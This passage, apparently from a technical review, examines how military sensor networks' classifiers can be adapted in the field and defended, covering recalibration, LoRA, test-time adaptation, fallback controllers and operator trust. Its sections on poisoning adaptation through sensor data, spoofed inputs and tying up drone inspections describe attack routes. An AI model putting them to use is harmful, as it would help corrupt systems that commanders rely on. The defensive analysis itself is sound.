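*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution by running two conformal martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the inputs and their labels together. If only the inputs change, and only mildly, the method adjusts without raising an alarm. If only the second martingale raises an alarm, the relation between input and label has probably changed. In the valley, a new kind of decoy that sounds like a truck could cause this. But the method needs labels, perhaps from drone pictures, and it does not show whether anyone intended the change.

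The number of sensors affected also helps distinguish a change in conditions from a sensor fault. Rain should affect all twenty geophones, while a loose mount should affect only one. But an opponent who controls the gateway can alter all the reports at once, and a false satellite signal can shift the position readings of a whole swarm. In those cases, revising the world model whenever many sensors disagree with it, as Jha and colleagues suggest, would fit the model to the opponent's false data.

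A source outside the network, such as a rain gauge, may be more useful. Suppose either rain or tampering caused an alarm, and rain is ten times as likely. The gauge then reads dry, which happens in 5% of cases when rain is the cause and 80% when tampering is. Because a dry reading is 16 times as likely under tampering, the odds change from 10 to 1 against tampering to 16 to 10 in favour, a probability of about 62%. That justifies a closer look but does not confirm tampering.

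If an opponent waits for rain, the gauge can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it reads wet under both. Driving a friendly truck past the sensors, as in the test for sensor 7, would still help. Wet ground should weaken the truck's vibrations in much the same way at every sensor on similar soil, so a sensor that reacts differently is suspect.

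## Adapting the model during a mission

When a change alarm goes off and the evidence points to rain rather than tampering, the gateway must decide how much of its model to change. Resetting the temperature parameter that corrects its confidence changes only one number, while retraining on the valley's sounds can change millions, and nobody in the field can confirm that the retrained model is better. The options below are ordered from least to most invasive.

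| Change | Data needed | Computing in the field | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Some checked reports | Almost none | The model still confuses the same sounds |
| Switch to a stored model | A way to recognise the condition | Storage for each model | The gateway picks the wrong model |
| Customize from a description | A few words about the site | One extra small network | The description leaves out what matters |
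| Adjust an add-on module | Labelled examples or confirmed successes | Training or storing a small part | Earlier skills get worse |
| Learn from a few labels | Perhaps 100 labelled recordings | Minutes on a small computer | The labels describe only the hour in which someone collected them |
| Update on unlabelled data | Whatever the sensors pick up | Repeated training | The model reinforces its own errors |

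### Changes that leave the weights alone

Recalibration can do more than lower the confidence. If only the mix of traffic has changed, the gateway can correct each share for how common the class has become:

corrected share ∝ old share × (frequency now / frequency in training)

Suppose the training recordings contained as many vehicles as decoys, and decoys now outnumber vehicles nine to one. A sound with shares of 0.84 for "vehicle" and 0.11 for "decoy" gets corrected values of 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 and 0.11 × 9 = 0.99. "Decoy" is now slightly more likely, although the model's weights haven't changed. The gateway needs checked reports to estimate the nine-to-one ratio. Each class also has to sound the way it did in training, which would no longer be true if the decoys were heavier.

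An army can also prepare separate models for dry ground, wet ground and strong wind, and let the gateway switch between them. Engineers can test each model before the mission, which they can't do with a model that changes in the field. However, storing several models takes more memory. CACTUS, a civilian system of this kind, keeps a small classifier for each condition. In *Chorus*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured its memory use on a phone at 854 megabytes, compared with 470 for their own system.

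Chorus, which is also civilian, adapts one model to a new site using a short description of the surroundings and no data from that site. During training, it learns from paired recordings and descriptions how a change of conditions alters the signals. In use, it weighs the sensor data against what the description predicts. In the hardest test, the researchers trained it to recognise six activities from phones carried in trouser pockets, then moved the phone to the belt. With labels for 1% of the training data, Chorus was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 23.3% for a model that used only the sensor and 17% for guessing.

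A description alone does not help much. When the researchers simply added one to the sensor data for a phone worn on the wrist, accuracy fell from 47.1% to 46.4%. "Wet clay, light wind" would therefore help in the valley only if the training sites had included enough kinds of soil and weather for the system to learn how wet clay affects vibrations. One advantage of having an operator type in the description is that an opponent beside the road cannot alter it.

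### Add-on modules

An add-on module leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small extra part. The common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B has 1,000 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The device trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. It can remove the module later and get the original model back, which makes mistakes easier to undo. The adapters in the zone-based intrusion detector described earlier follow the same general idea.

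Even a small module can make a model worse at what it could already do. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of improving robots after deployment. The company Skylark Labs led the work, which covers defence tasks such as sweeping for explosives. Using LoRA to adapt a standard control program to varied conditions lowered its success rate on the original test by 5 to 7 percentage points on all five physical platforms (a robot arm, a robot dog, a humanoid, a drone and an off-road vehicle).

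Their own system adapts without retraining anything in the field. It keeps a library of skills, each recorded from a demonstration, and fits the nearest one to the current scene. The system stores a case as a new entry when the model's confidence is low, the situation is near the limit of what that skill covers, and a check confirms that the action worked, so that it can start from that entry next time.

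The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. The success rate rose from 74.0% to 87.9% for single skills and from 70.3% to 80.5% for ten mission scenarios. But for whole tasks it rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the platform. For the drone and the vehicle, with 90 test runs each, that is roughly two more successful runs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

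Singh and colleagues tested forgetting only in simulation, with five environments one after another. Success in earlier environments fell by an average of 0.5 points with their system and 11.4 points with LoRA. They warn that the system can keep and reuse a wrong entry, and they have not measured how often it stores one. The system handles only variations on skills it already has, such as a heavier load. In the valley, it might extend "truck on gravel" to "truck on mud", but it could not add a class of vehicle it had never encountered.

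### Learning from a few labels

The experiment most similar to the valley case comes from the University of Illinois, the Army Research Laboratory and other institutions. *On the Efficiency and Robustness of Vibration-based Foundation Models for IoT Sensing* describes a classifier that first learns from about 21 hours of unlabelled sound and ground vibration. The researchers make altered copies of each recording, for example by shifting or rescaling it, and train the network to produce similar internal features for copies of the same recording and different features for different recordings. They then freeze the network and train only a final layer, using labels from the new site.

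The experiment used four sensor nodes at an outdoor site and four vehicles that drove past them: a car, an off-road vehicle and two ground robots. It consisted of 23 runs of about ten minutes each over two days. The first day was quiet. On the second, the wind was strong, and other research teams walked, talked and ran generators near the sensors. Every model learned only from the first day's labels. The table gives the accuracy of one of the two network designs.

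| Labels used | Quiet day, trained from scratch | Quiet day, pre-trained | Noisy day, trained from scratch | Noisy day, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 95.3% | 54.5% | 66.4% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% | 67.4% |
| 10% | 74.3% | 94.3% | 41.8% | 69.2% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 83.1% | 28.4% | 55.5% |

With 1% of the labels, roughly 100 two-second recordings, the pre-trained model was right more than twice as often on the quiet day as the one trained from scratch. Freezing most of a network is not enough alone to get this result. A network first trained on labelled recordings from other sites reached only 63.7% when the researchers retrained just its last layer on all the new labels.

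The results from the noisy day are less encouraging. The pre-trained model lost about 25 to 30 points from one day to the next, with the same vehicles and sensors. With the other network design and all the labels, training from scratch did slightly better than pre-training on the noisy day, at 67.7% compared with 65.6%. The researchers did not retrain any model on labels from the noisy day, so the experiment shows how little labelling an army needs to set up a classifier before a mission, but not how well a few new labels would restore its accuracy when the wind picks up.

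Such a repair would at least be quick. In *VibroFM*, an extended version of the study, Kimura, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the training on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. For one model design, a training step with 128 recordings took 2 seconds and 35 megabytes of memory when only the last layer changed, compared with 30 seconds and 858 megabytes for the whole network. If only the last layer were trained, even 200 passes through 100 labelled recordings would take less than seven minutes.

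The extended study is also relevant to the convoy order, which required a class that the valley's model lacked. One of the robots, a Husky, did not appear in the pre-training data. After learning from labelled examples, the model identified it correctly in 363 test recordings and confused it with another vehicle in 50. A few labelled recordings of passing tracked vehicles might therefore be enough to add the missing class, if someone can make them before the convoy arrives. Kimura and colleagues call their evidence "anecdotal".

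Labelled examples can soon be of little use for adapting a model. *CREWS* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a civilian study, used eight receivers to recognise six human activities from disturbances in WiFi signals. After pairs of receivers swapped places, an earlier method, FewSense, scored 17.84%, about as good as guessing. Ten-shot adaptation, which uses ten labelled examples per activity, raised this only to 27.24%, although the same procedure had given 91.40% before the swap. Chen and colleagues explain that a fixed set of examples cannot represent receivers whose signals keep changing, arriving late or dropping out.

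CREWS fell only from 98.80% to 91.24%. Its server averages the features from whichever receivers respond in time, so their number and order do not matter. Its training also includes late and missing data. In this test, preparing a model for disruption worked far better than repairing one afterwards. But the team that designed CREWS also designed the test and adapted FewSense to it.

### Making labelled data on the spot

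A device can also make its own labelled examples. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models* (Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes WildFiT, a system that does this for civilian cameras that identify wild animals. Before deployment, WildFiT cuts animals out of labelled pictures. In the field, it pastes them onto recent pictures of the empty scene, so each new picture has a correct label. It tests the model on these pictures and retrains it only if accuracy has dropped.

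Across 27 locations in the Serengeti, WildFiT was right 88.9% of the time. A model that learned from its own guesses about passing animals was right 58.3% of the time. In a separate test at the same locations, a model that never changed was right 70.0% of the time, so learning from its own guesses probably made the model worse. Even a model that learned from correct labels for the passing animals was right only 71.3% of the time, because too few animals of each species came by.

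The test before each update saved a lot of energy. At one location, nearly 1,000 checks over 37 days led to seven updates. The whole system used 11.2 watt-hours, about as much as three AA batteries hold. Retraining only the last layer of the network gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for a moderate selection of weights and 89.5% for the whole network.

The valley's gateway could similarly mix stored recordings of trucks with noise from tonight's wind and rain. This would prepare the model for a noisier background, but not for how wet soil changes the truck's own vibration, because adding noise leaves the recorded vibration unchanged.

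### How entropy minimization can go wrong

Nobody has to label anything for test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on the unlabelled data it is processing. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *Tent* (2021). It adjusts the weights to reduce the entropy of the model's outputs, averaged over a batch of recordings:

H = −sum of p(class) × ln p(class)

new weights = old weights − η × slope of the average H

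where η sets the size of the step. Tent changes only the weights that rescale and shift the network's internal features. It also recomputes the usual level and spread of those features from the current batch. If rain halves every vibration, this rescaling may undo much of the harm.

Entropy falls as one share approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so each step makes the model more confident. With two classes, let s be the raw score for "vehicle" minus the raw score for "decoy", and let p be the share for "vehicle". The slope of the entropy with respect to s is −s × p × (1 − p). A step taken directly on the score therefore changes it by

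η × s × p × (1 − p)

This has the same sign as s, so the step favours whichever class is already ahead. The true class appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose the model assigns a decoy shares of 0.6 for "vehicle" and 0.4 for "decoy", which gives an entropy of 0.67. Several updates later, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy has fallen to 0.33, which counts as progress. But the penalty used in ordinary training, −ln of the share for the true class, has risen from 0.92 to 2.30. Because the model uses the same weights for every recording, it may now also misclassify decoys that it used to classify correctly. A model that assigns "vehicle" a share of 1 for every sound has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

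The method works when most of the model's top answers are correct at the start, because the confident, correct answers then shift its answers on similar recordings in the right direction. This is less likely the more a change in conditions has degraded the model. A gateway that monitors average confidence would not detect when the method fails, because confidence rises throughout adaptation.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation methods on long streams of photographs whose distortions kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Zhang and colleagues tried updating Chorus on 5, 10 or 20 unlabelled samples per activity from the belt. The results were unstable, and more samples did not reliably help.

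### Poisoning through the data stream

Test-time adaptation learns from whatever the sensors record, and an opponent can partly control what they record. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) placed a small share of malicious images in the batches a model was adapting to, which caused the model to misread unaltered images in the same batch. All six adaptation methods they tested were vulnerable. A model with fixed weights and fixed feature averages does not have this weakness, because one input cannot affect its output for another.

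The damage can also last beyond the batch. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) reduced a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% with ten poisoned samples. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such studies assumed too powerful an attacker, for example one with full knowledge of the model or access to other users' data. Under more realistic limits, they found the adaptation methods more robust than earlier work had suggested, but still vulnerable.

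As in the attacks on detectors, the attacker could alter digital images exactly, which an opponent beside the road cannot do. But the opponent in the valley may not need that precision. If the model tends to label the empty carts that cross every night "neither", entropy minimization raises its confidence in that label each night, until a real vehicle with a similar vibration gets the same label. The opponent can also choose when the model learns by disturbing the sensors enough to set off the change alarm.

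Methods that use labels are harder to poison, but they depend on the source of the labels. If a drone photographs a convincing dummy truck and the gateway accepts the picture as proof of a real one, the model is trained on a false label that is treated as certain. A stored success, as in the system by Singh and colleagues, is only as reliable as the check that confirmed it. If devices share what they learn, a compromised node can also poison the model through the updates it sends.

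### Reference tests, limits, resets and rollback

The most direct protection is to test every update on trusted reference data. These are labelled recordings that the army stored before the mission and that nothing in the field can alter. Suppose the gateway holds 100 of these recordings. If the old model classifies 88 correctly and the updated one classifies 71 correctly, the gateway rejects the update.

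This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the update corrected 4 of the old model's errors and introduced 21 new ones. If the two models were equally good, each of these 25 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this bad for the update would occur about once in 2,200 tries. A drop from 88 to 86 would be much harder to distinguish from chance. The gateway should therefore compare each update with the original model as well as the latest one. If it compares only with the latest model and tolerates a loss of three recordings each time, ten updates can lower the score from 88 to 58 without being rejected.

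The check can also reject a good update, because the reference recordings come from the dry test range and the valley may now be wet. The recordings can reveal a loss of accuracy on dry ground, but they can't measure accuracy on wet ground. Suppose the old model is right 55% of the time on wet ground and the updated one 80%. The old model still scores higher on the dry recordings, 88% to 71%, so the gateway keeps it and makes 25 more errors per 100 sounds in the wet valley than it would with the update.

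A poisoned update can pass the test for a related reason. If the opponent has taught the model to ignore one new kind of vehicle, and none of the 100 recordings contains it, the updated model may again get 88 right.

The gateway therefore needs some fresh labels from a source it trusts. The army could drive its own vehicles past the sensors 20 times. Suppose the old model correctly identifies 11 of these passages and the updated model 16, correcting six errors and introducing one. Luck alone would produce a split at least this favourable about 6% of the time, so the result is not conclusive. Together with the reference result, though, it suggests that the update suits wet ground but not dry ground. The gateway can then keep both models and switch between them.

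WildFiT compromises by pasting animals from a stored collection onto backgrounds from the site. The labels are trusted and the backgrounds change with the site, but an opponent could still influence those backgrounds, for instance by running a generator near the sensors. The pictures are also limited to animals in the collection.

Limiting each update reduces the harm that any one batch of data can do. The gateway can restrict updates to the last layer, cap how far the weights may move from their original values, or hold new data for a few days before learning from them. The cap has to apply to the total distance, because 50 updates that each move the weights by 0.1 in the same direction move them by 5 in total. Capping the weights also limits behaviour only imperfectly, since a tiny change can reverse the model's classification of a borderline sound.

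Periodic resets return the model to its original state and force an opponent to start again. They can also help when there is no opponent. In tests by Press and colleagues, a method that reset the model at regular intervals did as well as the more elaborate methods or better. But a reset discards useful learning as well as harmful learning. If the ground stays wet for a month and the gateway resets every night, it has to learn about wet ground again every morning.

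With rollback, the gateway keeps earlier versions of the model and a record of the data behind each. If the army finds out on Friday that sensor 7 has been under the opponent's control since Tuesday, it can restore Monday's version and relearn from the other sensors. Storage is a minor problem because the pre-trained network that Kimura and colleagues timed takes up 25 megabytes, and when only the last layer changes, the gateway needs to store only that layer for each version. But someone has to discover the compromise first, and restoring the model does not undo decisions that commanders have already based on the model's reports.

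### SAIL-ON and changes to the rules

All these updates assume that the task stays broadly the same. DARPA (2019) set up its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to study larger surprises, such as unexpected actions by an adversary and unfamiliar terrain. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The research teams added grades of easy, medium and hard. In the valley, a new kind of cart would be a new object, while the convoy order would be a new goal.

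The programme scored detection and recovery separately. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles for testing AI agents, uses the programme's two detection measures, which are the share of trials in which the agent correctly detects the novelty and the delay before it does so, counted in tasks. The best delay score is 1, for an agent that reports the change on the first altered task. For recovery, NovPhy measures both the final success rate and the area under the curve of success over time. For example, if one agent succeeds in 20%, 40%, 60% and then 80% of tasks in four equal periods after a change, and another succeeds in 80% throughout, both have a final score of 0.8, but the areas are about 0.5 and 0.8. The smaller area reflects the first agent's slow recovery, which would matter to a convoy that arrived in the first period.

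An independent evaluator tested several teams' agents at the board game Monopoly. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, and partway through, the evaluator made a change that lasted for the rest of the trial. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports the results of one agent, which won 76.5% of its games before any change. It detected between 32% and 90% of the changes, depending on their type and difficulty, and in every category it detected at least as many as its best competitor.

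An agent can detect a change and still have no useful response to it. For the hardest new classes of object, the agent detected 48% but won only 28.9% of its games, little better than the 25% that four equal players would each expect. The best competitor detected half as many of these and won 43.2%. For the hardest changes in how the game represented information, the agent detected only 32% but won 81.6%, probably because those changes hardly affected its play.

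*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) applies the scoring to a simulated mission to destroy a target. An agent gets 1 point if it detects and understands the novelty and completes the mission, and 0 if it loses friendly forces or runs out of time. It gets 0.5 if it detects the novelty and understands it just well enough to justify calling off the mission. An agent that maximised its average score would therefore carry on whenever its chance of success was above 50%, even if failure meant friendly casualties.

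## Deciding what to do when the system is in doubt

When the gateway rates its own report of a vehicle as uncertain, it can act on the report anyway, wait for more readings, send a drone or wake another sensor, switch to a fallback rule, or ask a person. Every option has a drawback, including waiting. The best choice depends on how likely the report is to be right and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

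### A threshold derived from costs

The commander in the valley can send a patrol to intercept a reported vehicle. The patrol has to drive a mined road, and most of the vehicles carry only supplies, so the commander sets the cost of a needless patrol at 9 and the cost of missing a real vehicle at 1. If p is the chance that the vehicle is real, then

expected loss from sending a patrol = 9 × (1 − p)

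expected loss from waiting = 1 × p

The two are equal at p = 0.90, so the gateway should recommend a patrol only above that. In general, acting is better when

p > cost of needless action / (cost of needless action + cost of missed action)

At a stated confidence of 0.92, the expected loss is 0.72 for sending a patrol and 0.92 for waiting, so the gateway recommends the patrol. But if only 77% of such reports are right, the expected loss is 9 × 0.23 = 2.07 for sending a patrol and 0.77 for waiting. Over 100 such reports, a commander who sends a patrol each time would lose 130 units more than one who ignores them all.

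Poor calibration does no harm here if it leaves the decision unchanged. For example, if a report has a stated confidence of 0.60 but a true chance of 0.45 of being correct, the decision is to wait either way. Engineers should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold, where an average over all reports can hide a large error. The commander has to judge how serious each kind of mistake is. If the commander rates a needless patrol at 4 instead of 9, the threshold drops to 0.80.

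### When a second look is worth the cost

A drone flight is a third option. If a flight adds a loss of 0.2 and the picture always settles the question, the expected loss is 0.2 for any p. Flying the drone is then better than waiting when p is above 0.2, and better than sending a patrol straight away when p is below about 0.98. At p = 0.92, the flight reduces the expected loss from 0.72 to 0.20. It also protects against bad calibration, since the loss is still 0.20 if the true chance is 0.77.

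Real pictures are less reliable. If the drone recognises 90% of real vehicles and mistakes 10% of decoys for real ones, the expected loss with a flight is about 0.36 when the true chance is 0.92 and 0.48 when it is 0.77. Both are still well below the loss from sending a patrol immediately.

When only one drone is free, the gateway should send it where a picture would reduce expected loss the most, which is not always to the report it is least sure about. Suppose the gateway has a confidence of 0.50 in one vehicle report and 0.92 in another. For the first, it would wait, with an expected loss of 0.50, and a perfect picture would save 0.30. For the second, it would send a patrol, with an expected loss of 0.72, and a perfect picture would save 0.52. The drone should therefore inspect the second vehicle.

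More readings from the same microphone are easy to collect, but they may all share the same noise, and the vehicle keeps moving while the system collects them. At 10 metres per second, it travels 1.8 kilometres during a three-minute drone flight. The convoy has ordered a warning within one minute, so the system cannot wait for the drone.

### Answering only some cases

If the gateway passes doubtful reports to a person, it makes fewer errors on the rest. Engineers describe this trade-off with two numbers:

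coverage = reports answered / all reports

selective risk = errors among the answered reports / reports answered

Drawing the curve of error against coverage means sorting the model's answers on labelled recordings from most to least confident and computing the error rate at each possible cut-off. In an invented example, the model gets 150 of 1,000 reports wrong.

| Most confident reports answered | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
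|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 10 | 2% |
| 800 | 80% | 48 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 150 | 15% |

If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 15%. The error rate would stay at zero up to 85% coverage if every correct answer ranked above every wrong one.

The curve depends only on the order of the reports when ranked by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the confidence values but not their order, so the curve stays the same. A model can therefore rank its reports well and still assign them the wrong probabilities, and the 0.90 threshold will then be in the wrong place.

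At 80% coverage, a person receives the other 200 reports, of which the model got 102 wrong. These are the hardest cases, and a person who has only the same windy recording may do little better. The overall error rate also doesn't show which kinds of reports the gateway leaves unanswered. If 20 of the 1,000 reports concern heavy trucks and 18 of those are among the 200, the gateway answers only two reports about the vehicles that matter most. The curve also comes from the test range, and in strong wind a fixed confidence cut-off may leave far more reports unanswered while the error rate among the rest goes up.

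### The Simplex arrangement

When no drone or person is available in time, the system needs a fallback that engineers have already tested. The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a standard way to provide one. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

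Take an unmanned supply vehicle that a neural network steers at 10 metres per second. Its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs

speed² / (2 × braking) = 100 / 10 = 10 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the vehicle travels another metre between checks. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes once an obstacle is closer than 11 metres. At greater distances, even a badly wrong network cannot make the vehicle hit that obstacle before the next check, as long as it cannot raise the speed.

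This guarantee depends on the braking force and the measured distance. If wet ground halves the braking force, a vehicle that starts to brake 11 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 6.7 metres per second. If the distance comes from the same camera and network that failed to recognise the obstacle, the monitor may never intervene.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme applied the idea to systems with learned components. Jha's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* describes the programme's goal as "continual assurance", in which engineers provisionally establish at design time that a system is safe, then keep monitoring and re-evaluating the system as it and its surroundings change. In 2020, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and colleagues demonstrated such a design on a neural network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's position on the runway. Several kinds of monitor checked the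 system as it ran, and the design kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

Shreyas Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested a variation of this approach with a small indoor car. Because abrupt switches between controllers make driving uneven, they blended the two controllers' commands and adjusted the weight given to each as the car drove. The car left its track about 60% less often than with the network alone.

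In both projects, engineers could define danger as a distance from a line, and slowing down was usually safe. The valley's classifier has neither advantage. Its fallback might be to report every strong vibration as an unidentified object, without trying to recognise decoys. If this rule reports 95% of vehicles and 60% of decoys, then ten vehicles and 90 decoys produce about 64 reports, of which 15% concern real vehicles. That may be acceptable for warning a convoy, but it is useless for deciding where to send a patrol down a mined road. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each mission.

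They also have to decide when the complex model may take over again. If the gateway switches back as soon as its confidence recovers, gusts of wind could make it switch back and forth every few minutes. It can avoid this by requiring, say, ten minutes of steady confidence first.

### Provoking doubt on purpose

An opponent can trigger any of these responses deliberately. If each drone inspection takes ten minutes, the valley's two drones can make 12 an hour. If an opponent sends 30 ambiguous carts and one real truck in an hour, the truck has a 61% chance of avoiding inspection. Placing a noisy generator beside the road may be cheaper. If the gateway withholds doubtful reports, the noise stops it from reporting, and if it switches to the fallback rule, the operators get many false alarms.

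An opponent who can alter the data directly can attack more precisely. In 2021, Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv of the Technion in Israel made small changes to images that left the labels a network assigned unchanged but made it more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Because the labels stayed the same, measuring accuracy would not have revealed the attack, but a system that referred its least confident answers to a person would have referred mostly right ones.

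The Army research alliance IoBT REIGN wants its systems to slow down when conditions change, which it calls controlling the "decision cadence". It says it aims to balance an accurate and timely picture against resilience to manipulated data. These goals conflict here because an opponent can slow the network down by making conditions appear to change.

Some design choices limit the harm. When no drone is free, the gateway can go back to comparing the expected losses of acting and waiting, instead of stopping until a drone returns. It can keep one drone for randomly chosen inspections, so that ambiguous carts never tie up both drones. Doubt about three sensors at the north end need not affect how the gateway treats the other 17. A sudden rise in doubtful reports is also worth reporting, because interference at the north end may mean that the opponent is about to use that area. But a network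 that keeps working under interference acts on weaker evidence, which an opponent may also exploit.

### Reassigning the network after a change of orders

The relief convoy's order requires a warning of tracked vehicles within a minute. Under the first order, each of the 20 sensors sent one summary a minute, so a summary could be nearly a minute old before the gateway ran its model. If the radio channel carries 50 messages a minute, the sensors cannot all report every ten seconds, because that would take 120 messages. But the six sensors closest to the convoy's route can report that often, using 36 messages, while the other 14 keep reporting once a minute.

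To choose the six, the gateway has to estimate what each sensor adds to those already chosen. Say the best one hears 60% of tracked vehicles on the approaches. Its neighbour hears 55%, but mostly the same ones, so it adds only 10 percentage points. A sensor at a distant bend hears just 30%, but the first sensor misses all of them. The distant sensor is the better second choice because it raises the total to 90% instead of 70%. The gateway can repeat this step until it runs out of messages or battery charge. It also has to free computing time, perhaps by no longer analysing decoys, and report to the commander which parts of the old task will suffer.

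The harder problem is that competence at the old task does not carry over to the new one. If five of every 100 vehicles are tracked, a model that calls every vehicle "wheeled" is right 95% of the time and never gives a warning. The old model may have learned to ignore the vibrations that distinguish tracks from wheels, because they did not help it separate vehicles from decoys. Its calibration, conformal sets and competency forecasts also apply only to the old classes.

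The losses from each kind of error change too. If a false warning to the convoy counts as a loss of 1 and a missed one as a loss of 19, the gateway should warn the convoy whenever the probability of a tracked vehicle is above 0.05. If engineers checked the model's calibration only near 0.90, its probabilities may be far off near 0.05. If it outputs 0.04 when the true probability is 0.15, the gateway sends no warning, and the expected loss is 2.85 instead of the 0.85 expected from warning. Until someone has tested the model on tracked vehicles, the gateway should treat its reliability on them as unknown and rely more on drones and people. The gateway should also verify that the order is genuine, because a forged order could redirect the whole network without deceiving any sensors.

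### Opponents who hide their aims

A network can predict an opponent's next move better if it has information about the opponent's aim. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most points. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed actions and infers a scoring system that would explain them. The usual methods assume that the observed party pursues its aim openly, but an opponent has good reason to hide it.

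In 2019, Xiangyuan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Illinois introduced non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning for this situation. They model it as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and only one side knows the true aim. The defender holds a probability for each possible aim and updates it after every move:

new probability of an aim ∝ old probability × chance of this move if that were the aim

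An opponent who would make the same move whatever the aim leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A small invented game illustrates the effect. One of two tracks leads to a depot, and only the opponent knows which. On each of two nights, the opponent sends a team down one track and the army posts its only patrol on one track. The opponent scores 1 point when its team takes the depot track while the patrol is on the other. Sensors record which track the team took, but the army does not learn the score. On the first night, the army can only guess, so it tosses a coin.

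| Where the army posts the patrol on the second night | Opponent's best plan | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the track used the first night | Wrong track first, then the depot track | 1 |
| On a track chosen by tossing a coin | Depot track on both nights | 1 |
| On the track used the first night, three times in four | Either plan | 0.75 |

Always trusting the first night's move is as bad for the army as always ignoring it. The army does best by following the evidence three times out of four, because the opponent then can't average more than 0.75 with any plan.

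Longer games quickly become too complex to solve by hand. Zhang and colleagues break them into a chain of one-step games, each of which includes the effect of a move on the defender's probabilities. A second, related game gives the defender's strategy. In simulations of a computer network under attack, their method had advantages over an existing one that did not allow for deception. But the defender must start with a complete list of possible aims. If the opponent is really trying to make the army use up its drone batteries, and that isn't on the list, the calculation will spread the probabilities over the wrong aims.

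### How people respond to a machine's confidence

If the gateway asks an operator for help, the benefit depends on whether the operator steps in at the right moments. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues found in 2021 that people did not trust an image classifier more when it displayed its confidence. Their trust depended largely on how accurate the classifier was.

Warmsley, Choudhary, Rego and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, suspected that the displayed confidence was the cause, because the classifier in the earlier experiment had used its raw softmax score. They modelled their experiment on that one and compared two classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One used the raw softmax score as its confidence. The other took its confidence from a second neural network, which read the classifier's internal features and was trained to output 1 for right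 answers and 0 for wrong ones.

The participants were 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, which ran the study. They took part in two rounds of eight, and each worked through 50 pictures with each classifier. The classifier indicated whether it needed assistance, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over and type a label. Afterwards the participant saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust in the classifier. The table gives the averages for the first round.

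| | Raw confidence | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors that the person let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Each classifier got about ten of the 50 pictures wrong, so people let through nearly half the errors with raw confidence and about a quarter with the better estimate. Reported trust was 34% higher with the better estimate in the first round and 52% higher in the second. Warmsley and colleagues treat this rise as a by-product, since more trust alone could lead people to rely on the machine too much.

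The experiment is good evidence that the quality of a confidence estimate affects how people use it, but the participants' task was much easier than an operator's in the valley. The researchers picked clear pictures of single objects, such as ships and dogs, which a person can label at a glance. An operator listening to a windy recording is a far less reliable fallback. The participants also all had experience with AI, had nothing else to do, and saw after every picture how the classifier had performed. The study compared only two kinds of confidence, so it does not show whether temperature scaling would have done as well as the second network.

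The design's method for deciding when to ask for help would be risky in the field. In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below 50%. This threshold fell by five percentage points whenever the participant refused a request and rose by five whenever the participant took over uninvited. An operator under fire who ignored six requests would lower it to 20%, so the system would ask less often when the operator had lost track of it. The second round replaced this rule with a network that predicted whether the participant would help, which has a similar weakness. A threshold based on the consequences of error would not fall when the operator was too busy to respond.

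Constant requests also burden the operator. Warmsley and colleagues cite research in which monitoring a stream of information cues added to people's workload. They also describe a system by Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) that displays its confidence only when this is likely to improve the person's decision. The system displayed its confidence less often and still kept people from relying on it too much or too little. For the gateway, this would mean showing the operator a confidence score near the patrol threshold and omitting it where it could not change the decision.

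### What US policy requires

The main US rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover the valley's microphones, gateway and camera drones unless the army connected them to a weapon.

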